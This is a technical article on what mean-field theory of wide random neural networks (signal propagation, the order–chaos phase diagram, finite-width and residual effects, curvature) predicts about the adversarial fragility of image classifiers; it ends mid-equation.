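# What mean-field theories of deep networks predict about adversarial fragility and robustness

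## Wide random networks and adversarial examples

Mean-field theory describes a very wide neural network with random weights by a few averages instead of its individual weights. These averages include the typical size of the signal in each layer and the correlation between the signals that two different inputs produce. The theory's equations describe how these quantities change from one layer to the next, and they become exact as the width goes to infinity. They predict whether two nearby inputs drift apart or merge as they pass through the layers, which makes the theory a natural candidate for explaining adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has altered very slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gives a wrong answer. It is less clear whether the theory does explain them, because it concerns averages over random networks, while an attacker looks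 for the worst case in one trained network.

### Feed-forward networks and random weights

A feed-forward network turns one list of numbers into another through a sequence of layers. The input $x$ is a vector with $n$ entries; for a greyscale picture, each entry is the brightness of one pixel. A layer consists of units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies every number that arrives from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function $\phi$, the activation. Writing $x^0 = x$ for the input, layer $l$ computes

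$$h^l = W^l x^{l-1} + b^l, \qquad x^l = \phi(h^l), \qquad l = 1, \dots, L,$$

where the matrix $W^l$ holds the weights and the vector $b^l$ the biases. The entries of $h^l$ are the pre-activations. The number of units in a layer is its width $N$, and the number of layers $L$ is the depth. The last layer usually leaves $\phi$ out. In a classifier with two classes the sign of a single output number $f(x)$ gives the answer, and the inputs with $f(x) = 0$ form the decision boundary.

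Two activation functions recur in this literature. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, so its output always stays between those values. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is $\phi(h) = \max(0, h)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Training starts from randomly chosen weights and adjusts them by gradient descent, in small steps that lower the network's error on example data. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) studies signals in deep networks using the standard theoretical set-up. Each weight comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, and each bias from one with mean zero and variance $\sigma_b^2$. (In the first layer $n$ takes the place of $N$.) Dividing by $N$ keeps a unit's sum of $N$ terms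 from growing with the width. For a given activation and depth, the weight variance $\sigma_w^2$ and the bias variance $\sigma_b^2$ determine the statistics of the whole network.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $r$ to an input, chosen so that the network's decision on $x + r$ differs from its decision on $x$. "Small" needs a measure, and there are three common ones:

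- the ℓ1 norm, $\sum_i |r_i|$, the total change over all entries;
- the ℓ2 norm, $\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}$, the ordinary Euclidean length;
- the ℓ∞ norm, $\max_i |r_i|$, the largest change to any single entry.

These norms scale very differently with the input dimension. Changing each of the 784 pixels of a small image by 0.1 gives a perturbation with ℓ∞ norm 0.1, ℓ2 norm 2.8 and ℓ1 norm 78.4. The norms of the image itself scale the same way. As De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, an image with $n$ entries of order 1 has norms of order $n$ (ℓ1), $\sqrt{n}$ (ℓ2) and 1 (ℓ∞). It therefore helps to distinguish the boundary distance, the length of the smallest change that flips the decision, from the relative boundary distance, which divides that length by the length of the input.

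Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered adversarial examples in image classifiers and named them. Given an image and a wrong label, they searched for the change with the smallest ℓ2 norm that made the network assign that label while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. An exact search is hard, so they used an approximate optimisation method, which succeeded on every image they tried in every network. They altered a set of photographs so that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled them all "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Some perturbations also fooled other networks, including networks trained on different images, so they cannot be accidents of one set of weights.

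In that work, a network withstood typical random noise on the same images that smaller adversarial changes made it misclassify. The network had two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 100 units each and classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images. Adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel made it misclassify all of its training images. Gaussian noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused a 5% error rate.

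In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that adversarial examples arise mainly from the linear behavior of deep networks, not from their extreme nonlinearity, as researchers had first suspected. Suppose a single linear unit has $n$ inputs and output $w \cdot x$, and each input entry moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight. The ℓ∞ norm of the change is only $\varepsilon$, but the output moves by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight, because all the small changes push the output the same way. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and (for weights of equal magnitude) the output typically moves by about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. The adversarial change in output is therefore larger than the typical random one by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, or 28 for an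 MNIST digit with 784 pixels. This fragility does not require depth, since a single linear unit has no layers in which a perturbation could grow.

The argument led to a fast attack, the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and shifts every entry by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. With $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, it changed how GoogLeNet, another leading classifier, labeled a photograph. On MNIST, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test images. Training that kind of network on images with random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$ per pixel helped little, leaving the error under attack at 86.2%, while training it on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%.

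The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one.

### Why a wide random network is Gaussian

The mathematics of wide random networks rests on the central limit theorem. A sum of many independent random terms is approximately Gaussian, whatever their distributions, as long as each term has finite variance and none dominates the sum.

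Consider a network with one hidden layer, hold the input $x$ fixed, and draw the weights at random. The output is

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{N} W_j\, \phi\big(h_j(x)\big).$$

Each hidden unit $j$ has its own independently drawn weights, so the $N$ terms of the sum are independent and identically distributed. Each has mean zero and variance $(\sigma_w^2/N)\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(h)^2]$. Adding the bias gives $f(x)$ a variance of $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(h)^2]$, which does not depend on $N$. As $N$ grows, the distribution of $f(x)$ approaches a Gaussian. This requires the bias itself to be Gaussian, because it is a single term and not a sum of many.

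The same reasoning works for several inputs. The vector of outputs at $x$ and $x'$ is again a sum of $N$ independent terms, so in the limit the two outputs are jointly Gaussian. A random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian is called a Gaussian process. Its mean (here zero) and its covariance function $K(x, x') = \mathbb{E}[f(x) f(x')]$, also called the kernel, determine it completely. Radford Neal established this limit for one hidden layer in the 1990s.

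For deeper networks the natural move is induction. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, let the layers become infinitely wide one after another. The units of a layer all receive the same signals from below, which might seem to spoil the independence that the next layer needs. But their covariance is zero, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so the argument can start again one layer up. The result is a recursion for the kernel:

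$$K^1(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\frac{x \cdot x'}{n}, \qquad K^l(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u)\,\phi(u')\big],$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are Gaussian variables with mean zero, variances $K^{l-1}(x,x)$ and $K^{l-1}(x',x')$, and covariance $K^{l-1}(x,x')$. Three numbers go in at each layer, and everything else about the two inputs drops out.

This does not fully describe real networks, whose layers are all finite at the same time. At any finite width the lower layer is only approximately Gaussian, and the error might affect the layers above. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) proved in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* that the Gaussian limit still holds when all the widths grow at once, even at different rates. Their theorem requires a continuous activation that grows at most linearly, such as tanh or ReLU but not an exponential. The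 weights need not be Gaussian. Balasubramanian and Ross (2025), in *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks*, credit Boris Hanin with the general proof in 2023 and note that practitioners also use uniform and two-valued initial weights. Weights with infinite variance are an exception, since they can lead to non-Gaussian limits.

Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that at fixed depth the distance between a random network and its Gaussian process shrinks like a power of the width. Their bounds also cover the network's derivatives, and so its sensitivity to the input. Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, obtained an error of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ for width $N$ without assuming Gaussian weights. The approximation gets worse with depth. Celli's general result lets the depth increase with the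 width, but only as fast as $(\log_2 N)^{1/3}$, which rises from about 2.2 to 2.7 as the width goes from a thousand units to a million. A weaker condition is enough in some cases. For Gaussian weights, ReLU units and a single input, with suitable variances, the error is at most of order $L/N$, where $L$ is the depth, so the depth only has to be small compared with the width. Simulations by Matthews and colleagues also showed a larger gap for deeper networks of equal width.

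### Two theories called "mean-field"

The term "mean-field" comes from statistical physics. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) describes a mean-field system as one in which particles interact only through a common field, to which they all contribute about equally. Two quite different theories of neural networks are called mean-field theories.

One is the theory of random weights. *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) formulates its approximation as replacing each pre-activation with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. As Lee and colleagues remark, this yields exactly the kernel recursion above, so the mean-field equations and the Gaussian process are mathematically the same at initialization. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) treats "signal propagation" as another name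 for the same theory. The averages also describe single networks, because averaging over the units in a wide layer approximates averaging over random draws of the weights. Poole and colleagues found that their predicted signal lengths matched individual simulated networks with 1,000 tanh units per layer.

The other mean-field theory describes training. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) studies networks with one hidden layer whose output is $1/N$ times the sum over $N$ hidden units. It treats each unit's parameters as the position of a particle in a gas. The particles move during training, and for large $N$ a partial differential equation describes how their density changes. *Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks* (Nguyen, 2019) extends the idea to more layers, though without a rigorous proof,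 and distinguishes it from the random-weight work, which ignores learning and scales the weights differently.

Random weights in the first theory have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{N}$, just large enough for the sum over $N$ units to keep a finite spread. If the typical size is instead $1/N$ and the weights are independent with mean zero, the sum shrinks to zero as the width grows, and the network stays stuck at its initialization, as *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) explains. From here on, "mean-field theory" means the theory of random weights.

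### From growing perturbations to a flipped answer

The argument that a small change to the input can flip the output because small changes grow from layer to layer has four steps, and each could fail separately.

1. Small random perturbations must grow on average. Poole and colleagues computed a growth factor χ, the average factor by which one layer multiplies the squared length of a small random perturbation. Settings of $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ with χ above 1 form the chaotic phase, and those with χ below 1 the ordered phase. With χ = 1.2, twenty layers multiply the squared length by about 38.

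2. The average must reveal something about the worst direction. An attacker does not perturb at random. For a single output the best direction beats a typical one by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, as in the linear unit. For a whole layer the advantage depends on how unevenly the layer stretches different directions, and two layers with the same χ can differ in that.

3. A strong response must bring the decision boundary close. This does not follow automatically. Multiply the weights and the bias of the last layer by ten, and the output becomes ten times as sensitive to every change in the input, yet not one decision changes, because the output itself has grown tenfold too. To a first approximation the boundary distance is $|f(x)|$ divided by the length of the input gradient (the derivatives of $f$ with respect to the input), and a theory that predicts only the gradient has predicted half of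 the fraction.

4. The prediction must survive training. A random network has no correct answers for an attacker to spoil, and training moves the weights away from the distribution that the theory assumes. If they move very little, as in the regime that the neural tangent kernel describes, the initial statistics may still hold good. Practical networks, however, learn features from their data, and Celli notes that infinitely wide networks with the usual Gaussian initialization cannot do so.

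## How signals and small perturbations travel through a random network

The first of the four steps is to determine whether small random perturbations grow on average. Mean-field theory calculates this with two equations, one for the length of a single signal in each layer and one for the correlation between two signals. The slope of the second equation is the growth factor χ.

### The length of one signal

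Hold an input fixed and let

$$q^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (h_i^l)^2$$

be the mean square of its pre-activations in layer $l$, that is, the squared length of the signal per unit. In a wide layer this average over units equals the variance $K^l(x,x)$ of a single unit, so the kernel recursion with $x' = x$ gives

$$q^l = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\sqrt{q^{l-1}}\,z)^2\big] + \sigma_b^2 .$$

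Here $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable, and the recursion starts from $q^1 = \sigma_w^2 |x|^2/n + \sigma_b^2$. Poole and colleagues call the recursion the length map.

For tanh with any nonzero bias variance, the map drives $q^l$ to a single fixed point $q^*$, whatever the length of the input. Without biases, every signal shrinks to zero if $\sigma_w^2$ is below 1. If $\sigma_w^2$ is above 1, small signals grow and large ones shrink until both reach the same nonzero $q^*$. In each of these cases, the deeper layers carry almost no information about the length of the input.

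### Two inputs and the growth factor

Now send two inputs through the same network, and let $c^l$ be the correlation between their pre-activations in layer $l$. It is 1 if the two signals point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Lengths settle quickly, so both signals can be taken to have squared length $q^*$. The correlation then obeys

$$c^l = \frac{1}{q^*}\Big(\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(u)\phi(u')] + \sigma_b^2\Big),$$

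$$u = \sqrt{q^*}\,z_1, \qquad u' = \sqrt{q^*}\Big(c^{l-1} z_1 + \sqrt{1-(c^{l-1})^2}\,z_2\Big),$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standard Gaussian variables. The value $c = 1$ is always a fixed point, because then $u = u'$ and the bracket equals $q^*$. Identical inputs stay identical.

What happens to nearly identical inputs depends on the slope of the map at that point. For Gaussian variables, the derivative of $\mathbb{E}[\phi(u)\phi(u')]$ with respect to the covariance of $u$ and $u'$ is $\mathbb{E}[\phi'(u)\phi'(u')]$. The covariance here is $q^* c^{l-1}$, so the factor $q^*$ cancels and the slope is $\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'(u)\phi'(u')]$. At correlation 1 the two variables coincide, which leaves

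$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\big].$$

The squared distance per unit between the two signals is $2q^*(1-c)$. If $1-c$ is small, one layer multiplies it, and therefore the squared distance, by $\chi$.

A calculation with derivatives gives the same $\chi$. A small perturbation $v$ to the pre-activations of one layer changes those of the next by $Jv$ to first order, where the Jacobian $J$ has entries $J_{ij} = W_{ij}\,\phi'(h_j)$. The average of $|Jv|^2$ over the weights is $\sigma_w^2 \sum_j \phi'(h_j)^2 v_j^2$. If $v$ points in a random direction, its squared length is spread evenly over the units on average, and this expression becomes $\chi |v|^2$.

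This result averages over both the weights and the direction of $v$. Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, describe the same quantity as the mean squared singular value of the layer's Jacobian. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches a particular set of perpendicular directions. An attacker cares about the largest singular value, which the mean does not determine.

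### The phase diagram for tanh

The values of $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ determine whether a network is in the ordered phase (χ < 1), in the chaotic phase (χ > 1) or on the edge of chaos between them. Any choice of $q^*$ gives a point on the edge, with $\sigma_w^2 = 1/\mathbb{E}[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}z)^2]$ and the bias variance then fixed by the length map. For tanh, the edge starts at $\sigma_w^2 = 1$ with no biases and moves to larger weight variance as the bias variance rises. At $\sigma_b = 0.3$ it lies at $\sigma_w \approx 1.396$ ($\sigma_w^2 \approx 1.95$), according to *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2025).

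The edge bends because weights and biases have opposite effects. Both inputs receive the same biases, which make their signals more alike, while strong weights combined with the nonlinearity make them less alike. At a fixed bias variance, small weights leave $c = 1$ as the only fixed point, and all inputs converge. Past the edge, $c = 1$ becomes unstable and a new stable fixed point appears at some $c^* < 1$. As the weights grow, $c^*$ falls until any two signals are nearly perpendicular.

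In Poole and colleagues' simulations, networks with 1,000 tanh units per layer matched both the length map and the correlation map. Lengths often settled within about 4 layers, but correlations took about 20 because the correlation map lies closer to the line where output equals input.

Suppose a perturbation starts at 1% of the signal's length and passes through 20 layers. With χ = 1.2, it grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1.2^{20}} \approx 6.2$, to 6.2% of the signal. With χ = 0.8, it shrinks to about 0.11 of its original length, or 0.11% of the signal. Because χ is a slope at $c = 1$, it describes only small perturbations. In the chaotic phase, the two signals stop separating once their correlation has fallen to $c^*$.

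### ReLU networks

ReLU is unbounded, so the signal's length need not settle at a fixed value. A Gaussian pre-activation is positive half the time, so $\mathbb{E}[\phi^2] = q/2$ and $\mathbb{E}[\phi'^2] = 1/2$. The length map is therefore a straight line, $q^l = (\sigma_w^2/2)\,q^{l-1} + \sigma_b^2$, and $\chi = \sigma_w^2/2$.

Without biases, each layer therefore multiplies the squared length of the signal and that of a small perturbation by the same factor. At $\sigma_w^2 = 2.4$, twenty layers make a perturbation 6.2 times longer, as in the tanh example, but they lengthen the signal equally, so a 1% perturbation stays at 1%. The weight variance also cannot affect the network's decisions, because larger weights change the size of the output but not its sign, as with a rescaled last layer. We therefore cannot infer fragility from a value of χ above 1 without knowing how much the signal itself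 grows.

The correlation map confirms this. *Initializing ReLU networks in an expressive subspace of weights* (2021) gives it in closed form, and for independent weights without biases it reduces to

$$c^l = \frac{c}{2} + \frac{c}{\pi}\arcsin c + \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{1-c^2}, \qquad c = c^{l-1}.$$

The weight variance has dropped out. The slope is exactly 1 at $c = 1$ and smaller everywhere else, so two different inputs slowly become more alike. In *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) proved that $1-c^l$ falls as $9\pi^2/(2l^2)$, which is about 0.004 after 100 layers. In their analysis, the edge of chaos for ReLU is a single point, $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ with no biases, where the signal also keeps its length. This setting is He initialization.

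A measure of sensitivity should therefore compare the perturbation with the signal. Philipp, Song and Carbonell (2017), in *The exploding gradient problem demystified*, defined such a measure, the gradient scale coefficient. It is the relative change in a later layer per unit of relative change in an earlier one, for small random changes. Rescaling the layers without changing the predictions does not alter it. In random networks with 50 linear layers of 100 units, the coefficient did not explode for plain ReLU or for plain tanh at $\sigma_w^2 = 1$. It grew exponentially when they added batch normalization to either one, or layer normalization to tanh. Batch normalization keeps signals at a standard size by rescaling each unit across a group of inputs, and layer normalization does so by rescaling each input's signal across the units of a layer.

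The mean-field averages explain the difference for layer normalization. It fixes the signal's squared length at 1, so without biases each layer multiplies the squared relative perturbation by $\mathbb{E}[\phi'(z)^2]/\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2]$. For ReLU this ratio is 1. For tanh it is about 0.46/0.39, or 1.18, whatever the weight variance, so over 50 layers the relative length of a perturbation grows about sixtyfold even though the signal's length stays fixed.

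### Depth scales and trainability

In the ordered phase, the difference between two inputs shrinks as $\chi^l = e^{-l/\xi}$, with a depth scale of $\xi = -1/\ln\chi$ layers. This scale is 4.5 layers for $\chi = 0.8$, about 100 for $\chi = 0.99$, and infinite at the edge. In the chaotic phase, correlations approach $c^*$, with a depth scale that depends on the slope of the correlation map at $c^*$. In both phases, all pairs of inputs are equally correlated after several depth scales, so the output no longer reflects which inputs were similar.

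Gradients shrink or grow by the same factor per layer as they pass backward through the network. To train the early weights, gradient descent needs the derivative of the loss with respect to them, which depends on every later layer. *Deep Information Propagation* derives that the mean square of this derivative is multiplied by χ at each layer. Across 100 layers, χ = 0.8 reduces it to about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ of its starting value, and χ = 1.2 multiplies it by about 80 million. Measured gradients in random networks with 240 layers of 300 units vanished and exploded exponentially, as predicted. The derivation treated the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, although they are the same weights. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, later found that at any width, the squared length of a gradient that starts in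 a random direction at the output has exactly the same distribution over random networks as the squared distance between two nearby inputs after they pass through the network.

*Deep Information Propagation* also tested whether the depth scale limits training. The experiments used tanh-type networks of 10 to 300 layers with weight variances from 1 to 4, trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. Networks could be trained when their depth was at most about six times the correlation depth scale. For χ = 0.8, this limit is about 27 layers. The limit did not obviously depend on the dataset, the training time or which of two optimizers was used. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, removes the critical point because it switches off different units for two copies of the same input. Switching off 1% of the units limited the trainable depth to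 about 100 layers.

Caesar's more recent training runs show how strongly the initial variances matter in deep plain networks. Each setting used 100 tanh networks with 64 units per layer, trained for two passes through MNIST.

| Initial weights | Test accuracy, 32 layers | Test accuracy, 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_w^2 = 1/3$ (PyTorch's default), ordered phase | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| $\sigma_w^2 = 1$, the zero-bias end of the edge | 94.4% | 71.3% |
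| $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, chaotic phase | 93.9% | 56.7% |
| Edge of chaos, position chosen for the depth | 95.1% | 89.3% |

A network that gives the same answer every time has an accuracy of 11.4%. The comparison slightly favors the last row because those networks also had a rescaled first layer, which put the signal at its settled length from the start. At 32 layers, the last three settings perform about equally well, since moderately deep networks can be some distance from the edge and still perform well.

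Trainability is not the same as accuracy on new data, and Tamai and colleagues found that starting at the edge is necessary but not sufficient for the best generalization in deep networks. One reason is that the edge does not preserve every difference. If two tanh signals start with $1 - c = \varepsilon_0$, then after $l$ layers at the edge

$$1 - c^l \approx \frac{\varepsilon_0}{1 + \kappa\,\varepsilon_0\, l},$$

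where κ depends on the curvature of the activation and is about 0.23 at $\sigma_b = 0.3$. Very small differences survive almost intact, but large ones shrink. Take two images with correlation 0.5 and a perturbation 1% as long as the distance between them. After 100 layers the distance between the images has fallen to 28% of its original value while the perturbation has kept its length, so it is now 3.6% of that distance. A perturbation can thus gain on the differences between images even where χ is exactly 1.

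### Residual connections and normalization

Most modern deep networks use residual (or skip) connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If $s$ is the strength of the connection, the next pre-activation is $W\phi(h) + b + s h$. The random weights have mean zero, so their contribution and that of the skip connection add in the mean square, and a perturbation's squared length now changes by

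$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'^2] + s^2$$

per layer. This moves the edge of chaos, as *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) also shows. For ReLU without biases the critical weight variance becomes $2(1-s^2)$, which falls from 2 to 0.38 at $s = 0.9$.

At full strength, $s = 1$, χ exceeds 1 for any weights, the usual sign of chaos, but in a tanh network perturbations grow more slowly than exponentially with depth because the signal grows too. Each layer adds a bounded amount to the signal's squared length, so $q^l$ rises in proportion to $l$. Most units then sit on the flat parts of tanh, where $\phi'$ is nearly zero, and $\mathbb{E}[\phi'^2]$ falls as $1/\sqrt{l}$. The excess of χ over 1 shrinks at the same rate, so the product of χ over all layers grows only as the exponential of a multiple of $\sqrt{l}$. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, obtained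 this rate for gradients in tanh residual networks, which they say "hover over the edge of chaos", and showed that the gradients do not vanish. They also found that correlations approach their limit as a power of the depth, whereas those in a plain tanh network away from the edge do so exponentially.

ReLU is again the exception. In a full residual ReLU network, gradients with respect to the signal still grow exponentially with depth, but so does the signal. Hayou and colleagues showed that the correlation in a simple residual ReLU network approaches 1 at the same $1/l^2$ rate, up to a constant factor, as in a plain ReLU network at the edge of chaos.

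Adding layer normalization removes most of the dependence on the initial variances. Doshi, He and Gromov (2021), in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*, considered networks that normalize the pre-activations before applying $\phi$ and then add a skip connection. Let $A = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'(z)^2]$ and $B = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2] + \sigma_b^2$. The depth scale is

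$$\xi = \frac{1}{\big|\ln\big[(1-s^2)A/B + s^2\big]\big|},$$

and at $s = 1$ it is infinite for every choice of variances. The reason is that the signal's squared length grows as $Bl$, and normalization divides each new layer's effect on a perturbation by that length. Layer $l$ therefore multiplies the perturbation's squared length by about $1 + A/(Bl)$, and the product grows as a power of depth, $l^{A/B}$. For tanh without biases, where the relative length of a perturbation grew about sixtyfold over 50 normalized layers, adding full-strength skip connections cuts the growth to a factor of about 1.4.

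Another remedy is to shrink each layer's own contribution. *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks* (2026) describes scaling it by $1/\sqrt{L}$, so that $L$ independent random contributions have a sum of order one at any depth. Each layer then multiplies a perturbation's squared length by about $1 + a/L$ for some constant $a$, and the whole network multiplies it by at most $e^a$. It remains unclear whether residual networks train better with this scaling or with $1/L$. A related theorem in *Exploding and vanishing gradients in deep neural networks* (2026), which does not require a particular scaling, shows that if signals converge with depth, a residual connection keeps the network's long-run stretching rates closer to those of the identity map.

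The simple phase diagram is therefore a poor guide to current architectures. A deep plain network must be initialized near the edge of chaos, but a normalized residual network stays close to it for almost any initial variances.

### Finite width

At finite width, χ varies between networks and layers. The average over $N$ units fluctuates by a relative amount of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, and these fluctuations multiply from layer to layer. Caesar treats the logarithm of the squared distance between two nearby inputs as a random walk. Each layer adds $\ln\chi + a_1/N$ on average, where $a_1$ is negative and depends on the activation and the variances. For tanh with a bias variance of 0.05, $a_1$ is −1.68.

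The correction is negative because a product of random factors is usually smaller than its mean. Caesar illustrates this with a network in which each layer multiplies the squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The mean product over many such networks stays at 1 because a few networks have unusually many factors of 1.1. A typical network has about as many factors of 1.1 as of 0.9, and each such pair multiplies the squared distance by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

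Researchers had disagreed about whether finite width moves the edge of chaos. Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *The edge of chaos*, calculated corrections as a series in depth over width and found the critical point apparently unmoved, though they warned that their theory breaks down there. In simulations, however, the transition occurred at larger weights in narrower networks. Caesar reconciles these results by explaining that the series describes averages over networks, while a simulation shows typical behavior, and the critical points for the two move in opposite directions. For a typical tanh network at $\sigma_b^2 = 0.05$, the critical weight variance rises by about $8/N$, which is negligible for 1,000 units. At 64 units, the formula gives an increase of 0.12, compared with 0.14 in simulations.

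Small shifts add up in deep networks. At the infinite-width edge, a typical network of width 64 shrinks the squared distance between two inputs by a factor of 14 over 100 layers, so it is in the ordered phase. The variation between networks matters just as much. By Caesar's figures, the variance of the logarithm of the squared distance grows by about $4/N$ per layer, or $4L/N$ over $L$ layers. For 20 layers of 1,000 units, this gives a standard deviation of 0.28, and most networks have a squared distance within about a third of the typical value. For 100 layers of 64 units, the standard deviation is 2.5, and two networks with identical variances can easily differ by a factor of ten. The ratio of depth to width therefore determines how well χ describes any single network. Tamai and colleagues likewise concluded that the width must exceed a constant times the depth for the infinite-width description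 to hold.

None of this had much effect on accuracy after training. In Caesar's 96-layer networks, correcting the weight variance for finite width raised average accuracy from 89.3% to 90.3%, a difference within the statistical error.

### Finite depth and the Lyapunov exponent

In the study of chaotic systems, the Lyapunov exponent λ is the long-run average rate at which a small perturbation grows, on a logarithmic scale. After $L$ layers the perturbation is about $e^{\lambda L}$ times its original length. Since χ describes the squared length, Lesser and Chowdhury give the relation

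$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\chi$$

at a fixed point of the length map. The two examples above have λ = 0.091 and λ = −0.112. Caesar's correction fits the same formula, with $\ln\chi + a_1/N$ in place of $\ln\chi$. Tamai and colleagues found that tanh networks of width 50 already come close to the infinite-width value, while very narrow ones have a negative exponent at every weight variance they tried.

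Lesser and Chowdhury studied networks in which each unit randomly receives either tanh or Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU. To measure the exponent λ, they sent a signal and a slightly perturbed copy through the layers. At each layer they recorded the logarithm of how much the difference between the two had stretched, then shrank the difference back to its original size to keep it small. They averaged these logarithms over all layers after the first five. In networks with 500 units per layer, λ changed from negative to positive when about 83% of the units used Swish. In separate measurements, χ stayed near 1 at the same mixture.

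A true Lyapunov exponent requires infinitely many steps, but a feed-forward network has only $L$ layers, so Poole and colleagues call the behavior "transient chaos". Near the edge of chaos, the phase makes little difference in a shallow network. With χ = 1.01, twenty layers lengthen a perturbation by only 10%. The strongest results about the chaotic phase also hold only in the infinite limit. Hayou and colleagues note that a random tanh network becomes discontinuous everywhere when both width and depth go to infinity, so that arbitrarily close inputs give different outputs. A finite tanh network is always continuous and has finite sensitivity.

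A random perturbation does not grow very much at moderate depths. At χ = 1.2, twenty layers lengthen it by a factor of 6.2. For a single linear unit with 784 inputs, choosing the best direction instead of a random one increases the perturbation's effect by a factor of 28. Growth at χ = 1.2 would take about 37 layers to reach that factor.

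## How random networks bend input space

If every layer were linear, a network could stretch a perturbation a thousandfold and its decision boundary would still be a flat hyperplane in input space. Nonlinear layers bend as well as stretch, and Poole and colleagues extended the mean-field equations to measure how much. They found that bending accumulates exponentially with depth in the chaotic phase (χ above 1). Whether a bent boundary makes a classifier easier to attack is a separate question, and most of the evidence on it comes from trained image classifiers.

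### A circle in the first layer

Take a circle of pre-activations in the first layer,

$$h^1(\theta) = \sqrt{Nq^*}\,\big(u_0\cos\theta + u_1\sin\theta\big),$$

where $u_0$ and $u_1$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $q^*$ is the squared length per unit at which signals settle. The later layers turn this circle into other closed curves $h^l(\theta)$.

The tangent vector $v = dh/d\theta$ gives the direction and speed at which the point moves as θ increases, and $a = dv/d\theta$ is its acceleration. At each point, exactly one circle shares the curve's position, velocity and acceleration. This is the osculating circle. If its radius is $R$, the extrinsic curvature of the curve at that point is

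$$k = \frac{1}{R} = \frac{\sqrt{|v|^2|a|^2 - (v\cdot a)^2}}{|v|^3}.$$

A small radius means a tight bend. The word "extrinsic" signals that $k$ describes how the curve bends within the space around it.

Two other quantities, its length and the total angle through which it turns, describe the curve as a whole. The Gauss map sends each point of the curve to its unit tangent vector $v/|v|$ on the unit sphere. This vector changes only where the curve bends, so the length of the curve's image under the map, $T = \int k\,|v|\,d\theta$, is the total turning angle.

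A circle has total curvature $T = 2\pi$ at any size, since a circle with ten times the radius is ten times as long and has a tenth of the curvature at each point. A linear network can squash the circle into an ellipse, but $T$ is still $2\pi$, so any increase in $T$ must come from the nonlinearity.

### Stretch and curvature from layer to layer

In a wide network, the speed and the curvature are nearly the same all the way round the curve, so one number for each is enough. Let $g^l$ be the squared speed $|v|^2$ per unit, and let $k^l$ now stand for the curvature multiplied by $\sqrt{N}$, which removes the dependence on width. Poole and colleagues derived

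$$g^l = \chi\, g^{l-1}, \qquad (k^l)^2 = \frac{(k^{l-1})^2}{\chi} + \frac{3\chi_2}{\chi^2}, \qquad \chi_2 = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi''(\sqrt{q^*}z)^2\big],$$

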